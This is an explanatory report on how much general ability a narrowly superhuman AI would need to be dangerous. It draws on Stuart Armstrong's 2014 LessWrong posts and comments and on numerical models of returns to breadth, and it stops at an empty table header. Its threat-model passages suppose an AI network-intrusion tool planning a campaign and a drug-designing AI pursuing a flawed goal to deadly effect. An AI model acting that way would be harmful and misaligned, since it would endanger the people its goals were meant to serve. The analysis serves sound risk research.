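# How much general intelligence a narrowly superhuman AI needs to be dangerous

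## The question, its terms and the 2014 exchange

Researchers commonly sort artificial intelligence (AI) into narrow and general systems. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as playing chess or planning routes. A general system could do most of what people can do and learn new tasks as they came up. Most writing about AI as a danger to humanity concerns general systems. In August 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that an AI between these two types might be dangerous if it had overwhelming ability in one field and only a little ability everywhere else.

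A program might break into computer networks better than any team of human specialists, yet write clumsy emails, lose track of a budget and fail most of the exams that an average school-leaver passes. It might still have some idea of how an organisation works, recognise that the backup servers matter more than the public website, and do things in a sensible order. The question is whether these modest abilities would be enough to turn a very good break-in tool into something that could plan and carry out a campaign.

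In this report, narrow ability is skill in one field, such as drug design or computer intrusion, that does not carry over to others. General ability is competence across many fields, including learning new ones and combining results from several into one plan. A lopsided system is an AI that is far better than the best people in one field but at or below ordinary human level in most others.

The imagined intruder has lopsided abilities, but strictly speaking so does a pocket calculator, so lopsidedness is not alarming in itself. In a passage that appears in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists familiar examples of superhuman skill in one domain: bats at reading sonar, calculators at arithmetic, and chess programs at chess. Armstrong's suggestion concerns what happens when a system like that gains a little breadth.

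### Three posts and their comments

Armstrong's argument began when he asked a different question, whether people on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members write a good deal about AI risk, were overestimating how likely general intelligences were. He raised it in a post there, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, which was up by 19 August 2014. He accepted the site's usual view that general intelligences deserve the most worry, but the concept struck him as suspiciously simple because it combines many separate abilities into the single judgement that a thing is intelligent.

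The history of the field gave him a reason for suspicion. AI researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence from the start, but had produced a series of narrow successes. Programs had won at chess without anything one would call understanding, and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. Cars could steer through traffic and do little else. He argued that anyone who had estimated the feasibility of general intelligence in 1956 should have lowered that estimate since. This part of his case has dated badly, because a single language model now writes code, translates, summarises case law and works through mathematics, which is much more breadth than the record up to 2014 suggested.

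But Armstrong mainly questioned a different assumption, which language models do not settle. It holds that a general intelligence, if people can build one, would be formidable in many domains at once, and that a good way to reach a goal in one domain is to build a generalist and let it specialise. Armstrong wondered whether a generalist might be very weak compared with a specialist. People with computers, and people in institutions, can handle more domains than people alone, but they still have blind spots. The usual explanations are local, such as bad incentives inside institutions or awkward interfaces between people and machines. He raised the possibility that these problems were all symptoms of one underlying fact, that generalising intelligence is very hard.

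He also expected two replies. The first was that one could network specialists together, which was his own standard mental image of a dangerous AI. The second was that one could build a program that is very good at writing special-purpose programs. He thought both relied on unproven assumptions. The first requires that very different intelligences can be connected usefully, and the second requires that a general talent for programming can exist without the general understanding it was supposed to replace. He ended by saying that he still believed general intelligence was possible.

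Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, replied with a question about evolution. People can specialise into an enormous number of economic and ecological niches. If specialists are better than a generalist who specialises, why had evolution not already filled those niches with specialist species? The assumption that Armstrong doubted would explain why it had not, so anyone who dropped it would need another explanation.

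Armstrong at first thought the analogy uninformative. He replied that evolution had not produced a satisfactory general intelligence, that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that human intelligence may have grown mainly out of competition among humans. The counterargument was that people had taken up chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any creature with an instinct for either. Armstrong partly conceded the point. He still held that humans are poor general intelligences by any objective measure, but said they are extremely successful, and took this as a sign that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way". He added that society took a long time to reach its present power, and that building on the work of earlier generations was central to this.

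The thread converged quickly on the question of danger. A commenter objected that an intelligence can be a threat without being smart in every domain, because one dangerous domain is enough. Another participant replied that this might be true if that domain could overwhelm the others, but that a narrow system has only one approach, which has to work, while a general system can search among many. The commenter agreed that a general system is more powerful, but said that a system that can kill everyone is already dangerous enough and that further power adds little to the worry. The other participant answered, "We seem to have drifted into agreement."

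Armstrong then edited the post to add a small numerical model that multiplies three abilities together. He also revised his conclusion, writing that the most effective and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow kind of intelligence.

Armstrong published two more posts on 21 August, about half an hour apart. *An example of deadly non-general AI* described a drug-designing program with a badly chosen goal, an example he credited partly to the philosopher Toby Ord. The post ended with the thought that a machine could still destroy people who outmatched it in almost every area. In *Another type of intelligence explosion*, he reported what he and Wei Dai had agreed on, and warned on that basis that a narrow system might suddenly gain some breadth without setting off any alarm.

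### Four senses of "general intelligence"

People in these threads used "general intelligence" in at least four senses, and some of their disagreements come from the word.

Armstrong's low opinion of human generality depends on a sense in which general intelligence is average performance over a very wide range of environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a precise form in 2007. Take an agent, π, and let it act in every environment that a computer program could simulate. In each environment μ the agent receives rewards, scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1. Write V for the total it can expect there. Its score is a weighted sum:

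$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score on this kind of measure. No computer can run AIXI, because its calculations range over all possible programs, and Armstrong noted that attempts to approximate it had not got far.

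He thought humans would score very low on the scale behind AIXI because they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine (an idealised computer) would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines, so it is strange to count this failure against humans in particular.

The formula raises a further difficulty because it gives complicated environments tiny weights, and the combined weight of all environments above a given complexity approaches zero as that complexity rises. Failing at them lowers an agent's score only slightly. The score depends mostly on short, simple, abstract programs that look nothing like the world humans evolved in, and how people would do on those is much less obvious. Another commenter found it plausible that humans would get reasonable scores, especially with a computer, and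 expected the result to depend heavily on how much thinking time the test allowed. He pointed out that someone could try it, but no one in the thread reported having done so, and Armstrong's low ranking of humans remains a guess.

The same sense lay behind a dispute about the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, these prove that if every possible world is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other. Armstrong had set them aside because nobody needs a machine that does well in every environment when most will do. A commenter went further and called them misleading, because they treat a chaotic world as no less likely than an orderly one. If simple worlds get more weight, as Hutter gives them, some methods do better on average than others. Someone replied that the full weighting is uncomputable, so any real machine uses an approximation and will do very badly in some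 rare worlds. That seems right, but a machine could still be good at nearly everything people care about.

Psychologists mean something different by general intelligence. When many people take many different mental tests, the scores correlate positively, so those who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on spatial puzzles too. The g factor is the statistical factor that summarises this pattern. In the simplest model, each test score is the person's g multiplied by the test's loading, plus something specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

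Armstrong called g a misnomer, and for his purposes he had a point. The correlations behind g show that people who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others, but not that they are good across all domains. Nor do they show that a single thing in the brain is responsible, since the same correlations would arise if different tests drew on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

The g factor also describes differences between people. If all members of a species were equally clever, they would have no measurable g factor, but they might still be able to learn chemistry. A comment in the thread concluded that the human correlation links specialised parts and is not guaranteed to hold for AIs. For example, a mathematician who is good with people does not usually use mathematics to model them.

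Some commenters tested the idea on sport. One argued that there is clearly a "sports quotient", since a 150-pound person will beat a 500-pound person at tennis, sprinting, basketball and most other things. Another pointed to the wide range of body types among Olympic athletes, each suited to one event. Both can be right, because a common factor can predict a lot across a whole population but matter less than specialized fitness among the world's best. A system far above the best humans in one field is an even more extreme case than those athletes, so correlations across ordinary people are weak evidence about its other abilities.

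A third meaning is the capacity to learn new skills. One commenter suspected that the closest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module". It would produce specialised modules for particular domains, rather than being intelligent about everything itself, much as a person might train first as a nurse and later as an accountant. On this view human learning is limited too, because people learn best what they can map onto ways of thinking they already have, such as spatial or social ones. The commenter guessed that a person with a few more of these built-in ways of thinking might look superintelligent to the rest of us.

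The LessWrong wiki's entry on *general intelligence* has a similar definition, centered on the ability to learn many domains for which one has no instinct. In the entry's example, a bee is born able to build hives and a beaver has an instinct for building dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Even humans are not perfectly general, according to the entry.

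General intelligence in this sense need not be a single mechanism. A later LessWrong post, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, treats that as a separate question. General intelligence would be "compact" if there were universal problem-solvers that were not bundles of many narrow ones. When Armstrong worries that the concept is too simple, he is largely worrying that intelligence is not compact. But a bundle of narrow parts that can learn new fields would not be harmless just because it isn't compact. Compactness would matter more for how such a system is built, and for whether its abilities arrive together or one at a time.

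The last sense came up in an argument about whether combining specialists is a solved problem. A commenter said it effectively was, and named the weighted majority algorithm. The algorithm gives a group of predictors equal weights, takes a weighted vote on each question, and halves a predictor's weight whenever it gets an answer wrong. With 16 predictors, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the vote will make at most 33, whatever order the questions come in. In general, the maximum is about 2.4 × (m + log₂ n), where n is the number of predictors and m is the number of mistakes the best one makes.

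The objection was that the hard part is combining abilities in different areas, such as connecting a program that handles people with one that predicts the stock market. One commenter replied that all prediction reduces in principle to predicting a sequence of bits, so there is only one area. Another doubted that the principle was much help in practice, since people do not learn to get along that way. A third hoped that specialists might at least learn to report more uncertainty about questions outside their field, which would make the votes easier to weigh.

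Then someone gave the example of planning an expedition, as Columbus did. The planner has to decide how much time to spend courting royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and work out how these tasks affect each other. Separate experts can say how much time each task needs, but somebody has to balance their answers.

The voting method doesn't fit this example. Voting works when all the experts answer the same question and their answers are scored after every round, but the shipwright and the courtier answer different questions, and the expedition sails once. The planner has to judge whether another week is better spent at court or in the shipyard. More time at court might raise money for a sounder hull, or the delay might make the expedition miss the sailing season. No specialist's training covers that judgment. This fourth sense of general intelligence, the ability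 to weigh and combine results from several fields, doesn't require mastery of each field. Columbus did not have to be a good shipwright, but he did need to know enough about ships to see how a bad report on the hull affected the rest of the plan.

In his summary in the third post, Armstrong refers to a level of general intelligence "such as that humans seem to possess". Humans gained their advantage from intelligence by learning things for which they had no instinct and combining what they learned in plans. General ability in the sense defined above is therefore skill acquisition and integration, along with whatever ordinary competence in many fields they bring with them. Armstrong cannot have meant average performance over all environments, because he rated humans low on it and still credited them with a great advantage. He also cannot have meant the g factor, which a single machine does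 not have.

A system can have one of these abilities without the other. If it learned new fields slowly or not at all, but could weigh what it already knew, it might manage a campaign in a familiar setting and fail when the setting changed. If it learned quickly but weighed poorly, it might gain many skills and use them badly.

### Two cases that strain the terms

The commenter who held that one dangerous domain is enough gave the example of uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He said a group of them running at 1,000 times normal speed would be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. He counted uploads as non-general by Armstrong's definition because they are good only at the things humans are good at.

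The person replying was sceptical, arguing that nobody worries about chicken minds at 1,000 times normal speed. They also doubted that ordinary people fail to take over the world because they don't live to 75,000 (75 years times 1,000). Another commenter thought the comparison with a long life missed something. Boxing an opponent at twice his speed is quite different from boxing him with twice his stamina, because the slower boxer may never land a punch. To an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human, one calendar day is nearly three years. It could spend more than sixteen hours considering its answer while its opponent took a minute to read the question.

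In the Legg–Hutter sense the uploads are narrow, and speed alone would not help them much in environments that human minds cannot cope with. In the sense of learning and combining, they are as general as anything known. They do not fit the definition of a lopsided system either, because their advantage is spread over everything humans do. So the example does not show that a narrow mind can be dangerous, and the remark about chickens in fact counts against that claim. Speed multiplies whatever a mind can already do, and fast humans sound frightening, unlike fast chickens, because humans have general ability to multiply. Both sides of the exchange relied on the premise Wei Dai had introduced with his question about evolution.

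The other case is a specialist program that a competent person uses. In these threads, a tool AI is a system that answers or designs on request and pursues no plan of its own. Armstrong's conclusion described an AI with a bare minimum of general intelligence and one great skill. A commenter pointed out that a tool AI combined with a human is exactly this, so he did not think tool AIs were safe.

It is unclear whether the system should include its user. A program that designs molecules has no general ability on its own. Together, the program and its user are far better than any chemist at one thing and ordinary at the rest, which makes the pair lopsided. In the first post, however, Armstrong used the combination of human and computer as an example of something closer to general intelligence than a person alone. Both descriptions are fair, because the pair has more breadth than the program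 and more depth than the person. Below, "lopsided" refers to the AI's own abilities. Cases where a person supplies the missing abilities are noted separately, because they also depend on that person being willing.

The third post led to a similar dispute about the drug-designing program. A commenter argued that anything able to act on a goal as broad as reducing human mortality would not be a narrow AI, but a general AI with merely human abilities in most areas and extreme expertise in a few. Armstrong answered that one could reduce the goal to simple measurements, with some biochemistry and epidemiology and a possibly flawed measure of health. The commenter thought he was sneaking in a lot with the measure of health. Whether or not the commenter was right about the program, his description comes very close to the definition of a lopsided system. He was objecting to calling the program narrow,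 and his objection doesn't make it any less dangerous.

### What the agreement covered

In the third post, Armstrong reported that he and Wei Dai had agreed that some general intelligence, of the kind humans seem to have, is a great advantage, "though possibly one with diminishing returns", meaning that each further gain may add less than the one before. From this he inferred that a dangerous AI could have great narrow intelligence in one area and a little general intelligence in others.

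The word "possibly" matters in that sentence, because the thread under the first post contains an argument against diminishing returns, at least within the human range. A commenter took the mathematician John von Neumann as a sign that more general intelligence keeps helping right up to the top of that range. When a commenter suggested that a species might cross some threshold of understanding early and then take off, and that superhuman machines might therefore not be so hard to build, Armstrong replied that this needed a stronger result. A minimum of understanding and planning might go a long way without a small increment beyond human ability going a long way further, and he said that this was partly what he was wondering about. The exchange settled that the first portion of general ability is very useful, but not how useful the next portion is.

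There is a second slip in the words "a little". The agreement concerned the level of general intelligence that humans have. On a scale that runs up to AIXI, that may be only a little. It then follows fairly naturally, as Armstrong concluded, that something roughly as broad as a person, plus one overwhelming skill, could be dangerous. But he went on to say that an AI might still be "dumber than the average human in other domains" and that this might be enough. That claim concerns much less than human breadth. Human success gives it little direct support, because no human group has ever had to manage with so little. It could still be true if the great skill or a person makes up for the missing breadth, but it needs its own argument.

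The danger also depends less on diminishing returns than the summary makes it seem. One commenter observed that a reasonable chance of meeting a dangerous non-general system first is enough reason to worry more about such systems, even if general ones are not very hard to build. If some amount of breadth suffices for catastrophe, then a system with that amount is dangerous whether or not a broader one would be far more powerful. Diminishing returns affect whether a lopsided system can do nearly as much as a balanced one, and so whether a builder short of time or money would do better to stop adding breadth.

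Taken apart in this way, the 2014 position comes to four claims:

1. A little general ability adds a great deal to a system that already has one overwhelming skill.
2. Further general ability adds less than the first portion did.
3. An AI can be far above people in one field while staying at or below ordinary human level in most others.
4. Some systems of this kind are dangerous, on their own or with a person who supplies what they lack.

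The other claims could still be true if the second were false, but the argument depends on the third. If great skill in one field always improved an AI's other skills too, there would be no lopsided systems to worry about, and the dangerous AI would be the general one that LessWrong was already worried about.

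## What "diminishing returns" means: four models with numbers

Armstrong's summary allowed that general ability might have diminishing returns. Whether it does depends on how general ability combines with a system's other abilities, and on the scale used to measure the result. Four simple models give different answers. Their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured an AI's general ability on a scale of 0 to 100.

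### Marginal, percentage and cross returns

Suppose a system's power depends on its narrow ability, N, and its general ability, G. The marginal return to general ability is the power gained from one more unit of G while N stays the same. The percentage return is that gain divided by the power the system already had. If power goes from 10 to 20 to 30 as G rises one unit at a time, the marginal return stays at 10 while the percentage return falls from 100% to 50%. These returns are constant by the first measure and diminishing by the second.

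The cross return is how much the marginal return to one ability changes when the other increases. If a unit of G adds 50 to the power of a mediocre specialist and 500 to the power of an outstanding one, the cross return is positive, and economists call the two abilities complements. If a better specialist gains less from a unit of G, the abilities are substitutes. Armstrong's conclusion relies on the cross return at least as much as on diminishing returns, because he thought a little breadth would add a lot to the power of a system that already had one overwhelming skill.

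### Armstrong's product of three abilities

In the model Armstrong added to *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, each system has a social, a spatial and a scientific ability, each scored from 0 to 100, as well as an effort level (how hard it is to build) and a power level. Armstrong took Wei Dai's question about evolution to imply that a being with one very low ability would lose to a more general being, so he made power the product of the three abilities. A system at (0, 42, 98) therefore has no power.

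He asked readers to imagine three systems that take equal effort to build. The balanced one, at (10, 10, 10), has a power of 1,000. One at (20, 20, 5) has 2,000, and the specialist at (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. A builder who wants the most power should therefore build the specialist.

This result assumes that the specialist, with 110 points of ability, takes the same effort to build as the balanced system, with 30. If a builder could spread 110 points evenly for that same effort, the power would be about 49,300, nearly twenty times the specialist's. Armstrong suggested two reasons why raising a single ability might take relatively little effort, but gave no evidence for either. High social intelligence might be fairly easy to build but so specialised that adding spatial ability would disrupt it, and an AI might find it easier to improve itself repeatedly within a narrow domain.

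If both of the specialist's weak abilities dropped from 5 to 3, its power would be 900, less than the balanced system's. At 4, its power would be 1,600. So in this model the "bare minimum" of general intelligence is between 3 and 4, but that range depends on Armstrong's choice of 10 for the balanced system.

He also considered joining two specialists, at (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5). A perfect join would give (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. To illustrate his doubt about networking specialists, Armstrong supposed that their abilities might combine badly and give (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist has alone. If specialists combine that badly, a builder can't easily get breadth by joining several narrow systems.

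If both weak abilities have the same value, g, which stands for general ability, then power is 100·g². Raising g from 5 to 6 increases power from 2,500 to 3,600, a gain of 1,100, or 44%. Raising g from 50 to 51 increases power from 250,000 to 260,100, a gain of 10,100, or about 4%. In this model, general ability therefore has rising marginal returns but falling percentage returns.

Armstrong wrote that the product "basically bakes in diminishing returns". He was right in percentage terms, because each point added to one ability raises power by a smaller percentage than the last. He was also right about how a builder should divide a fixed number of points, because a point adds more power in a weak ability than in a strong one. At (100, 5, 5), one more point of scientific ability adds 500 to power and one more point of social ability adds 25. But marginal returns never fall in this model. If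 scientific ability rises alone, each point adds the same 500, and if the two weak abilities rise together, each step adds more than the last.

Whether the percentage or the absolute gain matters depends on what the power is used for. Suppose the system faces an opponent whose power is 2,500, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined power. Going from g = 5 to g = 6 raises that chance from 50% to 59%. Going from 50 to 51 adds nine times as much power but raises the chance by only about 0.04 of a percentage point. For anyone worried about losing to such a system, the chance of winning is the better measure, and by that measure returns diminish steeply.

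The units of ability are just as arbitrary. If a point meant a doubling of g, every point would multiply power by four, anywhere on the scale. An argument about diminishing returns needs units that mean something outside the model, such as the money a builder spends or the fraction of tasks a system completes.

### Weak links

Economists use the same multiplication to describe work in which one mistake can ruin everything. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, a firm makes something by completing n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's value expected to survive that worker's task, and output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. The model doesn't let a firm replace one skilled worker with several less skilled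 ones, just as a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Kremer's model has positive cross returns, so a firm gains most from a skilled worker in the last task when its workers in all the other tasks are skilled too. He therefore predicted that skilled workers would end up working together. This supports the idea that a little breadth is worth more to a system with one great skill. But it also counts against lopsidedness, because the great skill is worth more to a system that is competent elsewhere.

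Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, accepted Kremer's O-ring story but changed his formula. Suppose there are five tasks, and workers never fail in a rich country but fail half the time in a poor one. Kremer's formula gives the rich country 32 times the output. Jones pointed out that this gap comes from assuming very large increasing returns, which the O-ring story does not require. One can instead raise each worker's q to the power 1/n before multiplying. A single zero still reduces output to zero, but halving every success rate now only halves output.

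The same correction applies to Armstrong's model. The cube roots of his products are 10 for the balanced system, 12.6 for (20, 20, 5) and 13.6 for the specialist. The order is the same, but the specialist's lead over the balanced system shrinks from 150% to 36%. Raising g from 5 to 6 now adds 1.75 to power, and raising it from 50 to 51 adds 0.84, so marginal returns also diminish. The 2014 argument gives no reason to prefer either version.

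Jones himself preferred a family of averages in which one number, ρ, sets how well a strength can make up for a weakness. For two abilities it is:

$$P=\left(\frac{N^{\rho}+G^{\rho}}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When ρ = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and each point of N fully makes up for a missing point of G. As ρ falls, the lower ability counts for more. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the corrected version of Kremer's product, and as ρ goes to minus infinity it becomes the smaller of N and G. Economists call this kind of formula constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 1/(1−ρ), and values below one describe weak links, where the lowest ability limits the result.

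When ρ = −1, the elasticity is one half and the formula simplifies to the harmonic mean, 2NG/(N+G). With narrow ability fixed at 100, general ability of 5 gives a power of 9.5, 10 gives 18.2, 20 gives 33.3, 50 gives 66.7, and 100 gives 100. The first five points of general ability add about 1.9 each, while the points between 50 and 100 add about 0.7 each. Power stays below 200 no matter how much general ability increases.

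The early points are also worth more to a better specialist. Going from G = 5 to G = 10 adds 8.7 when N is 100 but 3.3 when N is 10. The first fraction of a point is worth about the same to both, but returns diminish much sooner for the weaker specialist. This model best fits what Armstrong and Wei Dai agreed on.

But the harmonic mean is a bad model for Armstrong's specialist. With G at 5, raising N from 100 to 1,000 lifts power only from 9.5 to 9.95, so a tenfold improvement in N adds about 4%. A system with 10 in both abilities would have a power of 10, more than either specialist. With three abilities, the harmonic mean gives 10 for the balanced system, 10 for (20, 20, 5) and 7.3 for (100, 5, 5). Even the bad join at (21, 21, 5) does better, at 10.2. Armstrong's claim that the specialist is the one to build therefore holds only if strength in one ability can make up fairly well for weakness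 in another, which the harmonic mean does not allow.

The best-developed evidence on how much weak links limit output in practice is about whole economies. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. In the paper's simulations, automation speeds up growth for decades, but if AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, incomes would explode, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers about growth to the premise that tasks are weak links.

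These results don't transfer easily to a dangerous AI. Jones and Tonetti deliberately keep the list of tasks fixed, so farming always requires tilling the soil and planting the seed. An economy has to feed people even if its machines farm badly, but a system trying to do harm can skip the tasks it does badly if it can find a plan that works without them.

### A chain of steps

General ability can mean how reliably a system gets through the ordinary steps of a plan, such as reading a reply correctly or noticing that a deadline has moved. Suppose a plan has ten such steps, all of which must succeed, and the system succeeds at each independently with probability p. The whole plan then succeeds with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 35% at 0.9, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99.

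This produces a threshold. Raising each step's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the plan's chance only from 0.1% to 0.6%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 25 percentage points. Past 0.99, there is little left to gain. General ability does not have to be all-or-nothing to produce this threshold, because the plan's success rate will rise sharply over a short range even if p rises smoothly.

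The first units of general ability therefore add almost nothing in this model, unlike in the weak-link model. A little breadth helps only if it takes the system near the threshold, and longer plans raise the threshold. A hundred steps that each succeed with probability 0.99 all succeed only 37% of the time. Great skill at one special step multiplies the whole plan's chance of success, so it helps more when the other steps are reliable. Suppose there are ten other steps, each with probability p, and the special step's chance rises from 10% to 90%. If p is 0.95, the plan's chance rises from 6% to 54%. If p is 0.5, it rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

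Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this arithmetic to argue that small gains in an AI's accuracy matter more than they seem to. They asked how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistake drops to s. With independent steps the answer is:

$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of completing a plan of about 7 steps. At 99% the plan can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point to accuracy but makes the possible plan ten times as long. So the same improvement in models can show diminishing returns on a test of single steps and growing returns on a test of long tasks.

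They also tested the assumption that steps are independent. They gave language models a list of common words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the chance of a correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this experiment. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more errors after seeing their own mistakes. When they put more errors into the record of earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further.

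So a real chain can be less reliable than p¹⁰ suggests. But the models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem. In a test of how many steps a model could do in one go, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. The task tests only how well a model carries out a plan, because the researchers supplied both the plan and the facts, which a lopsided system would have to find for itself.

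In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord fitted the same kind of model to more realistic work. He used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software and research tasks, and measured each task's length by how long it took people. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so a system with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one.

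In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the chance of failure to change during a task, and for every AI system that chance fell as the task went on. On the curve Hamilton estimated for typical AI systems, the system in the example above would have about a 35% chance of success at two hours and about 6% at ten hours, where the simple chain gives 0.1%. It would do worse than the simple chain on short tasks. Ord added that METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives very different figures for extreme success rates, and that the data do not show which is right. Success still drops steeply as tasks get longer, but the threshold is less sharp than ten independent steps would make it.

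Retrying softens this effect further. If a system can notice that a step has failed and try again, a step that works half the time will succeed within four tries about 94% of the time. Ten such steps will then all succeed 52% of the time, compared with 0.1% without retries. Noticing failure is a general ability, and it might be easier to build than reliability.

A system can also change the chain of tasks. Dominic Coey's essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) applies Kremer's product to AI with very uneven abilities. If people can easily split a job into tasks and give each one to whoever does it better, human or AI, output is the product of the better performer's skill at each task, and the AI's weaknesses matter little. Coey expects the pressure to work around those weaknesses to also produce new sequences of tasks that AI does reliably, which an AI could complete alone with superhuman success.

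The arithmetic supports him. Rearranging a plan around a special skill can replace a good deal of general ability. The system that succeeds at ordinary steps 90% of the time completes a ten-step plan 35% of the time. Suppose it finds another ten-step plan in which six steps use its special skill, where it succeeds 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the plan rises to 62%, slightly more than the 60% it would reach by keeping the old plan and improving from 90% to 95% at every step.

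But someone has to find the new plan. To find it alone, the system must know what it is bad at and work out which goals it can reach without those skills. That takes the kind of weighing and combining Columbus needed for his expedition. Coey also notes that some messy jobs do not split up neatly. If each bundle of work mixes tasks the AI does superbly with tasks it does badly, the gains will be small.

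Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, studied a similar problem in firms. In their model, a person checks the output only at the end of a run of AI steps, so adding a step to the run saves a check or a piece of manual work but lowers the chance that the whole run succeeds. A firm can gain by letting the AI do a step that a person does better, if the AI already does the steps on either side. Better AI may have little effect until it is reliable enough for longer runs and the firm reorganises its work all at once.

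They also found that, in real work, the steps AI carries out cluster together far more often than chance would produce, and the same kind of step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. A language model supplied the order of the tasks for some of their data, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. For a lopsided system, the position of the weak steps could matter as well as their number. A person could handle a group of adjacent weak steps in one go, but would have to step in repeatedly if the same number were scattered through the plan.

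### Several routes to one goal

The objection that a narrow system "gets to try one thing" suggests a fourth model, in which general ability is the number of routes a system can try. If each route independently works with probability p, at least one of n routes works with probability 1−(1−p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, one route gives a 30% chance of success, two give 51%, three give 66% and five give 83%. The second route adds 21 percentage points and the fifth adds 7. Returns diminish from the start, without a threshold, so a system with one route gains more from finding another than a system with several.

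The cross return gives less support to Armstrong's conclusion. A second route with the same chance of success as the first adds p(1−p), which is largest when p is one half. It adds 21 points at p = 0.3 but only 9 at p = 0.9, because a system that usually succeeds at the first attempt rarely needs a second. More skill therefore makes breadth more valuable until p reaches one half and less valuable after that, so a system with an overwhelming advantage could have little use for more breadth.

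Equally good routes are also unrealistic for a lopsided system, because its other approaches would rely on its weak abilities. If its best route works 60% of the time and each of four others works 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five works is 67%. Extra routes have to be reasonably good to help much, and the same is true when each route is a long chain of steps. Three independent ten-step plans give a 72% chance that at least one works if each step succeeds 90% of the time, but a 0.3% chance if each step succeeds 50% of the time.

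The routes may also fail for a common reason. Suppose half of all targets are so well protected that nothing works, while on the other half each route works 60% of the time. A single route still succeeds 30% of the time on average. Two routes give 42%, three give 47% and five give just under 50%, and the chance never exceeds half, however many routes are tried. Good staff training could defeat all five of an attacker's phishing emails, but it would be less likely to defeat one email and four unrelated approaches.

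*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models that made many attempts at mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over 128 problems, the failure rate fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a single attempt hardly ever worked on some of them. Retries help much more with problems of moderate difficulty than with the hardest ones, so using the average chance of success to estimate the value of another attempt would overstate it.

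Extra routes also help an attacker less when defenders react to failed attempts. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020), an intruder moves through a network step by step, and the defenders detect and remove the intruder after a single failure. The risk to a target is therefore the chance of success on the best path, which is the product of the chances of success at each step. Five routes with a 30% chance each give the intruder a 30% chance overall, the same as one route. If each failure instead put the defenders on guard and halved the chance of success on later attempts, five routes would give about 48%.

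Breadth can still help an attacker who gets only one attempt, because it can improve their choice of route. Suppose five routes have chances of success of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. An attacker who picks at random succeeds 30% of the time on average, while one who can tell which route is best succeeds 50% of the time. Telling which is best takes some understanding of each route, but not great skill in any of them.

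It can also make the attacker harder to guard against. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models a defender who must protect every vulnerability and an attacker who needs to breach only one. In equilibrium, the attacker puts all its resources into one vulnerability chosen at random, and the defender spreads protection evenly. With ten vulnerabilities, the defender needs at least ten times the attacker's resources to keep the chance of a breach at or below one half. If the defender knew that the attacker could exploit only one particular vulnerability, it could put all its protection there, and the attacker would lose most of that advantage.

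Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. If a service depends on ten steps that each work 99% of the time, it runs 90% of the time. An attacker who makes one step fail half the time cuts that to 46%. Jones's example is a bad actor using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The attack can itself require a chain of steps, though, and in his example a person is there to help with it.

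### Returns to the first and later units

| Model | First units of general ability | Later units |
|---|---|---|
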